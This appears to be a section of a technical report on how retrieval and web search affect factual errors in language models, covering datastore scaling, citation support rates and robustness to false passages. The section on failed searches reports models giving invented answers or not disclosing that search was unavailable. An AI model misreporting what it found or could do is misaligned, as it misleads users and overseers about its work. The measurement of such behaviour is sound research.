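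Overshadowing probably persists as models grow, because rare facts still compete with popular ones in any large collection of text. The DeepSeek-V3 example shows that a model with 671 billion parameters can make this kind of error, but not that a smaller model would have done better. There is no good evidence that overshadowing errors increase with size among current models.

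## What retrieval removes and what it leaves

Retrieval means finding documents and giving them to the model with the question. The model can then read a fact instead of recalling it, which prevents many errors about rare facts and most invented references. Retrieval does less to prevent unsupported additions, because the model can still misread a page or cite it for a claim it doesn't contain. It also adds a source of error, since the retrieved text may be false.

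### From query to citation

Suppose someone asks when a small town's public library opened. A typical system answers in six steps, and each can go wrong.

1. Query. The model, or a program around it, turns the question into search terms. If two towns share a name and the query doesn't say which is meant, the results may concern the wrong library.
2. Search. A search engine looks for matching web pages, or a program searches a datastore, a fixed collection of documents split into short passages. The program usually represents the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. It returns the closest ones even if none contains the date.
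3. Selection. The system gives the model only a few passages, often three to five. The right one may rank sixth.
4. Reading. The model may mistake the year when building work began for the year of opening. It may see only a summary of the page, or the page may be wrong.
5. Answer. The model may ignore the passages and answer from memory, or add the architect's name from memory.
6. Citation. The model may attach the link to a sentence that the page doesn't support.

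A citation doesn't always show where an answer came from. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) cites a finding by Dassen and colleagues that models in retrieval systems added as many as 57% of their citations after producing the answer.

Research agents search many times and then write a long report, so errors can enter at more points. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines agents in which a planner divides up the work, several researchers each write a one-page note, and a writer combines the notes into a report. Each note usually has its own numbered list of sources. If the writer confuses source 3 in one note with source 3 in another, it will cite the wrong page for a correct claim. The writer also receives a list of web addresses and may base a sentence on a page's title alone.

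### Retrieval and model size

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then built datastores of different sizes from the same web collection and gave the models the five closest passages for each question. The nine tests ranged from science and common sense to the obscure facts in SimpleQA. They fitted this formula to the results:

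L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C × (N / 10⁹)^(−δ) × (D / 10N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR / 10⁹)

L is the loss, which falls as the model gives the right answer a higher probability. N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the datastore. P(N, D) is the loss without retrieval, and everything after the minus sign is the gain from retrieval. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each test.

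Smaller models gain more from the same datastore if δ is positive, and so do models with less training per parameter if ζ is positive. Both were positive on seven of the nine tests. On SimpleQA, δ was 0.81, so a model with a tenth of the parameters and the same amount of training per parameter would gain about 6.5 times as much (10^0.81 ≈ 6.5). The formula's predictions were off by about 6% on average for combinations of model size and training that Singh and colleagues left out of the fit.

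A datastore with one token per parameter gave the models a median of 91% of the largest gain observed, and datastores up to 20 times larger added little more. The logarithm in the formula describes these diminishing returns. For a model with 1 billion parameters, doubling the datastore from 1 to 2 billion tokens increases the gain by only about 5%.

A random billion tokens of web text can't contain most of the answers to SimpleQA, but a passage on a related subject can still raise the probability of the right answer, for instance by showing that the answer is a year. We therefore can't conclude that such a small datastore prevents 91% of the errors that retrieval could prevent. Preventing errors about rare facts probably takes a much larger collection, or one chosen to contain those facts.

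On the multiple-choice tests, retrieval mostly raised the probability of the right answer more in smaller models, but it raised accuracy more in larger ones. In an invented example, retrieval quadruples a small model's probability for the right answer, from 1% to 4%, but another option still has 7%, so the model's answer stays wrong. A larger model's probability rises by only half, from 20% to 30%, but that overtakes a wrong option at 25% and corrects the error. Factual errors depend on which answer the model gives, so size still matters when documents are available.

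Singh and colleagues also compared datastores of new pages with datastores of pages from the model's own training data. In models with at least 728 million parameters, the training pages gave 72–92% as much benefit as the new ones. This fits the evidence that models often fail to recall facts they have stored, because a page in the prompt removes the need for recall. But these small models probably never encoded many of the facts on those pages. The new pages also came from the same web collection and must have repeated many facts from the training pages. Retrieval should add more when the documents contain information that is new to the model, such as today's news or a company's internal records.

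Poor queries limited the gains on some tests. When Singh and colleagues wrote queries that resembled the right answer, retrieval worked better on the tests that depend most on knowledge but changed little on the others. Users can't write such queries because they don't know the answer.

By 2024, retrieval had already let smaller models beat larger ones on factual questions. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, built a datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens. On two sets of factual questions, Llama 2 7B with retrieval beat both Llama 2 13B and the newer Llama 3 8B, neither of which used retrieval. It needed fewer than 100 billion of the datastore's tokens to beat the 13B model. Retrieval did not let smaller models overtake larger ones on MMLU or a medical exam, both of which require more reasoning.

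Shao and colleagues saw no clear sign that the gains were levelling off, which seems to conflict with the 91% figure. But they plotted datastore size on a logarithmic axis, which can hide diminishing returns.

### Frontier models with search on and off

Search helps much larger models too, especially with rare facts. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 40% incorrectly without search. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model can reach 95.1% with web search. That is close to the ceiling, because about 3% of the test's answers are thought to be faulty. The questions and answers are public, so a search could occasionally find the answer key.

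Long answers show a similar effect. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* gives the share of false claims for five models with web search, on the same three kinds of prompt as its chart of models without search. In both cases, o3 listed the claims in each answer and checked them online.

| Model | Concepts, off → on | Specific people, places and things, off → on | Biographies, off → on |
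|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% → 0.6% | 1.8% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% → 0.9% | 3.1% → 1.9% | 7.8% → 2.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

Search helped most with biographies, where it removed about 73% of each GPT-5 model's errors. The smallest model, nano, made fewer errors with search than the full model did without it, but still made about twice as many as the full model when both could search. On explanations of concepts, search made little difference to the GPT-5 models, and o4-mini's error rate went up.

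Errors are more common in real use. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, compared with 12.7% for o3. Major errors appeared in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's replies and 22% of o3's. The models could search but may not have done so every time, and the automatic grader's judgments matched people's on only 75% of claims.

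### Real sources that don't support the claim

Fan and colleagues designed a harder test, in which they asked models questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and told them to cite a source for every factual claim. Another model then asked two follow-up questions. In the first three fields, an automatic judge picked up to five claims from each reply, fetched the sources and read them in full where it could, including PDFs. A claim failed if the source didn't exist, if the source's details were wrong, or if the source didn't support the claim. In programming, a whole reply failed if it installed, imported or called something that doesn't exist.

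| Field | GPT-5.2 with thinking, search off → on | Claude Opus 4.5, search off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Search lowered the average failure rate of both models but didn't help GPT-5.2 with law or Opus with programming.

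Search was much better at preventing false references than unsupported claims. On the questions about research papers, the share of claims with a false reference fell from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2 and from 39% to 7% for Opus. The share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell proportionally less, from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2 and from 84% to 30% for Opus. With search on, nearly every failed claim was unsupported by its cited source.

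One claim in the test cited the real SimpleQA paper but misdescribed its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". SimpleQA questions must have answers that don't change over time. A reader who only checked that the paper exists would miss the error.

Fan and colleagues suggest that titles appear all over the web, while the details of a paper usually appear only in its full text. Larger models likewise learn the names of things before their details. Search doesn't fully supply those details, because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. The judge could read PDFs, so it checked claims against text the models may never have seen. Opus also cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 more research papers, which may explain much of the difference between the two models.

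These rates are far higher than a typical user would see, because many of the questions concern obscure material. An unsupported claim may also be true. In a sample of just over 120 claims, the judge's verdicts matched human verdicts 97% of the time for references and 88% of the time for content.

In other tests too, real sources often fail to support the claims attached to them. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions. Almost every paper the agents cited existed, but 15.9% of the real ones didn't support the claims they were cited for. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so it may have rejected claims that the full papers support.

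*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two tests of research agents. In the first, the cited page supported the claim for 78% of OpenAI Deep Research's citations and 94% of those from Claude with search. In the second, which used tasks based on real requests to the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The two tests' scores aren't comparable, because the second test graded answers against detailed lists of criteria.

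Law has been a difficult field for retrieval. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues of commercial legal research tools that search a database of cases before answering, which found error rates of 17–33%. The search may return the wrong case, or the model may misstate what the right one decided. Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from that study. Even with web search, about a third of the claims their two models made failed the check. They counted individual claims, so their result doesn't show whether legal answers have become more or less reliable since the earlier study.

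These studies provide little evidence about how model size affects the use of sources. Fan and colleagues tested several sizes of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 without search and found that the larger models made fewer errors, but they tested only one model from each company with search.

### When the search finds too little

When a search fails or returns nothing useful, the model should say so. OpenAI tested whether its models did this by switching off search tools or making them return error codes. The older o3 gave a misleading answer, such as one with invented information, in 61% of these tests, compared with 11% for gpt-5-thinking. When a question referred to a missing image, o3's rate was 87% and gpt-5-thinking's was 9%. OpenAI had trained the newer model on impossible tasks like these and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

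Models were still getting better in 2026 at disclosing when they couldn't search. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) describes a simple test in which the model needs to search but can't. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as Astra not to mention that it couldn't search.

A page on the right subject that lacks the answer is probably harder for a model to recognise as insufficient than an error code, which is an obvious sign that something is missing. One model had this difficulty with outdated wiki pages in the Minecraft test by Thakur and colleagues.

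A search can also seem to confirm something false. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) examines models that recommend "skills", packages of instructions that an AI agent can install for particular tasks. When the models could search the web and were told to verify every name, 49% of the distinct skill names from Claude Sonnet 4.6 were still invented, as were 51% of those from GLM-4.5-Air. A web search can show that a phrase is in use without showing that a skill has that name. As with software packages, checking the registry would show directly whether the skill exists.

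Some models avoid most of these errors. GPT-5.4 mini also had search on, and only 6.5% of the names it suggested were invented. It suggested nothing for about half of the prompts, but GLM-4.5-Air did the same, so caution alone doesn't explain the difference. The study didn't test the same model with search on and off, so it doesn't measure the effect of search itself.

### False context and model size

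*PHRBench* (2026) tested whether larger models notice when a retrieved page is wrong, using 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. Each question came with either a true passage or one of several versions containing a false statement. The table shows how much accuracy fell when the passage was false, and how often the model explicitly corrected the false statement. The fifth column gives the fall in accuracy as a share of accuracy with a true passage.

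| Model | Accuracy, true passage | Accuracy, false passage | Loss, points | Relative loss | Corrected the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 24.6% | 20.6% | 4.0 | 16% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 44.5% | 38.0% | 6.5 | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 46.8% | 39.6% | 7.2 | 15% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 52.2% | 44.2% | 8.0 | 15% | 26% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 46.0% | 43.8% | 2.2 | 5% | 26% |
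| Qwen3, 32 billion | 48.5% | 41.0% | 7.5 | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 58.2% | 47.4% | 10.8 | 19% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 34.2% | 31.9% | 2.3 | 7% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 48.4% | 40.9% | 7.5 | 15% | 19% |

In all three families, larger models lost more percentage points of accuracy. *PHRBench* describes this as stronger models becoming more vulnerable, which is misleading for Qwen2.5. Every size of Qwen2.5 lost about the same share of its correct answers, and the smallest lost fewer points because it had fewer correct answers to lose. In Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, larger models also lost a larger share. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was less accurate than the 8-billion one when the passage was false, although it was more accurate when the passage was true. In every other comparison within a family, the larger model was more accurate even with false passages.

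Larger models also corrected the false statement more often, but a correction didn't guarantee a correct answer. The largest Qwen3 model corrected the statement in 39% of its replies, but only 25% both corrected it and reached the right answer.

GPT-5.2 lost 16.9 points of accuracy, the most of the 18 models, and corrected the false statement in under 4% of its replies. Its replies averaged 45 tokens, which left little room for an explicit correction.

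False passages based on outdated scientific theories hardly reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell most when passages misreported the conditions of the problem, but in those cases following the prompt may be reasonable. The experiment also put the passages directly into the prompt, so the models had no web address or other results to help them judge whether a passage was reliable.

Citations can mislead a model even without any text from the source. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (2026) reports that adding false citations to false claims increased errors in all three models tested. GPT-4o mini had the lowest error rate without citations but the largest increase with them.

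Khurana and colleagues extended the idea to true claims and real citations, in seven models. Each prompt contained a claim and a citation with an author, publication and year. Adding an invented citation to a true claim made all seven models more likely to get the claim wrong, for example by denying it. The increase was about 3 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2, by far the largest open model in the group, and about 4 for two models with roughly 4 billion parameters. It was 10 points for Gemma 4 31B, 20 for GPT-5.4 mini and 22 for Llama 3.1 8B. Size therefore didn't predict how well a model resisted invented citations, although differences in training between these model families could hide an effect of size.

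The wording of the attribution mattered, but the prestige of the publication made almost no difference. Openings such as "According to" followed by the source were among the two most harmful formats for five of the seven models. Giving only an author's name and a year was the least harmful format for six of them.

In Khurana and colleagues' results, Gemma 3 4B made errors on 42% of false claims with no citation and 24% of true claims with invented citations. DeepSeek V3.2 also did worse on false claims. Both results contradict the paper's statement that true claims with invented citations produced the highest error rate in every model.

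The size of the effect is also uncertain. The increase was greatest for general knowledge, where even the "real" citations came from unrelated papers in science, medicine or law. A medical paper is an odd source for a claim about a pop group, and a model's answer might reasonably include that objection. The automatic judge could not look up the sources, and it may have counted some of these objections as denials of the claim. In a retrieval system, the model would usually have the passage and could check whether it supports the claim.
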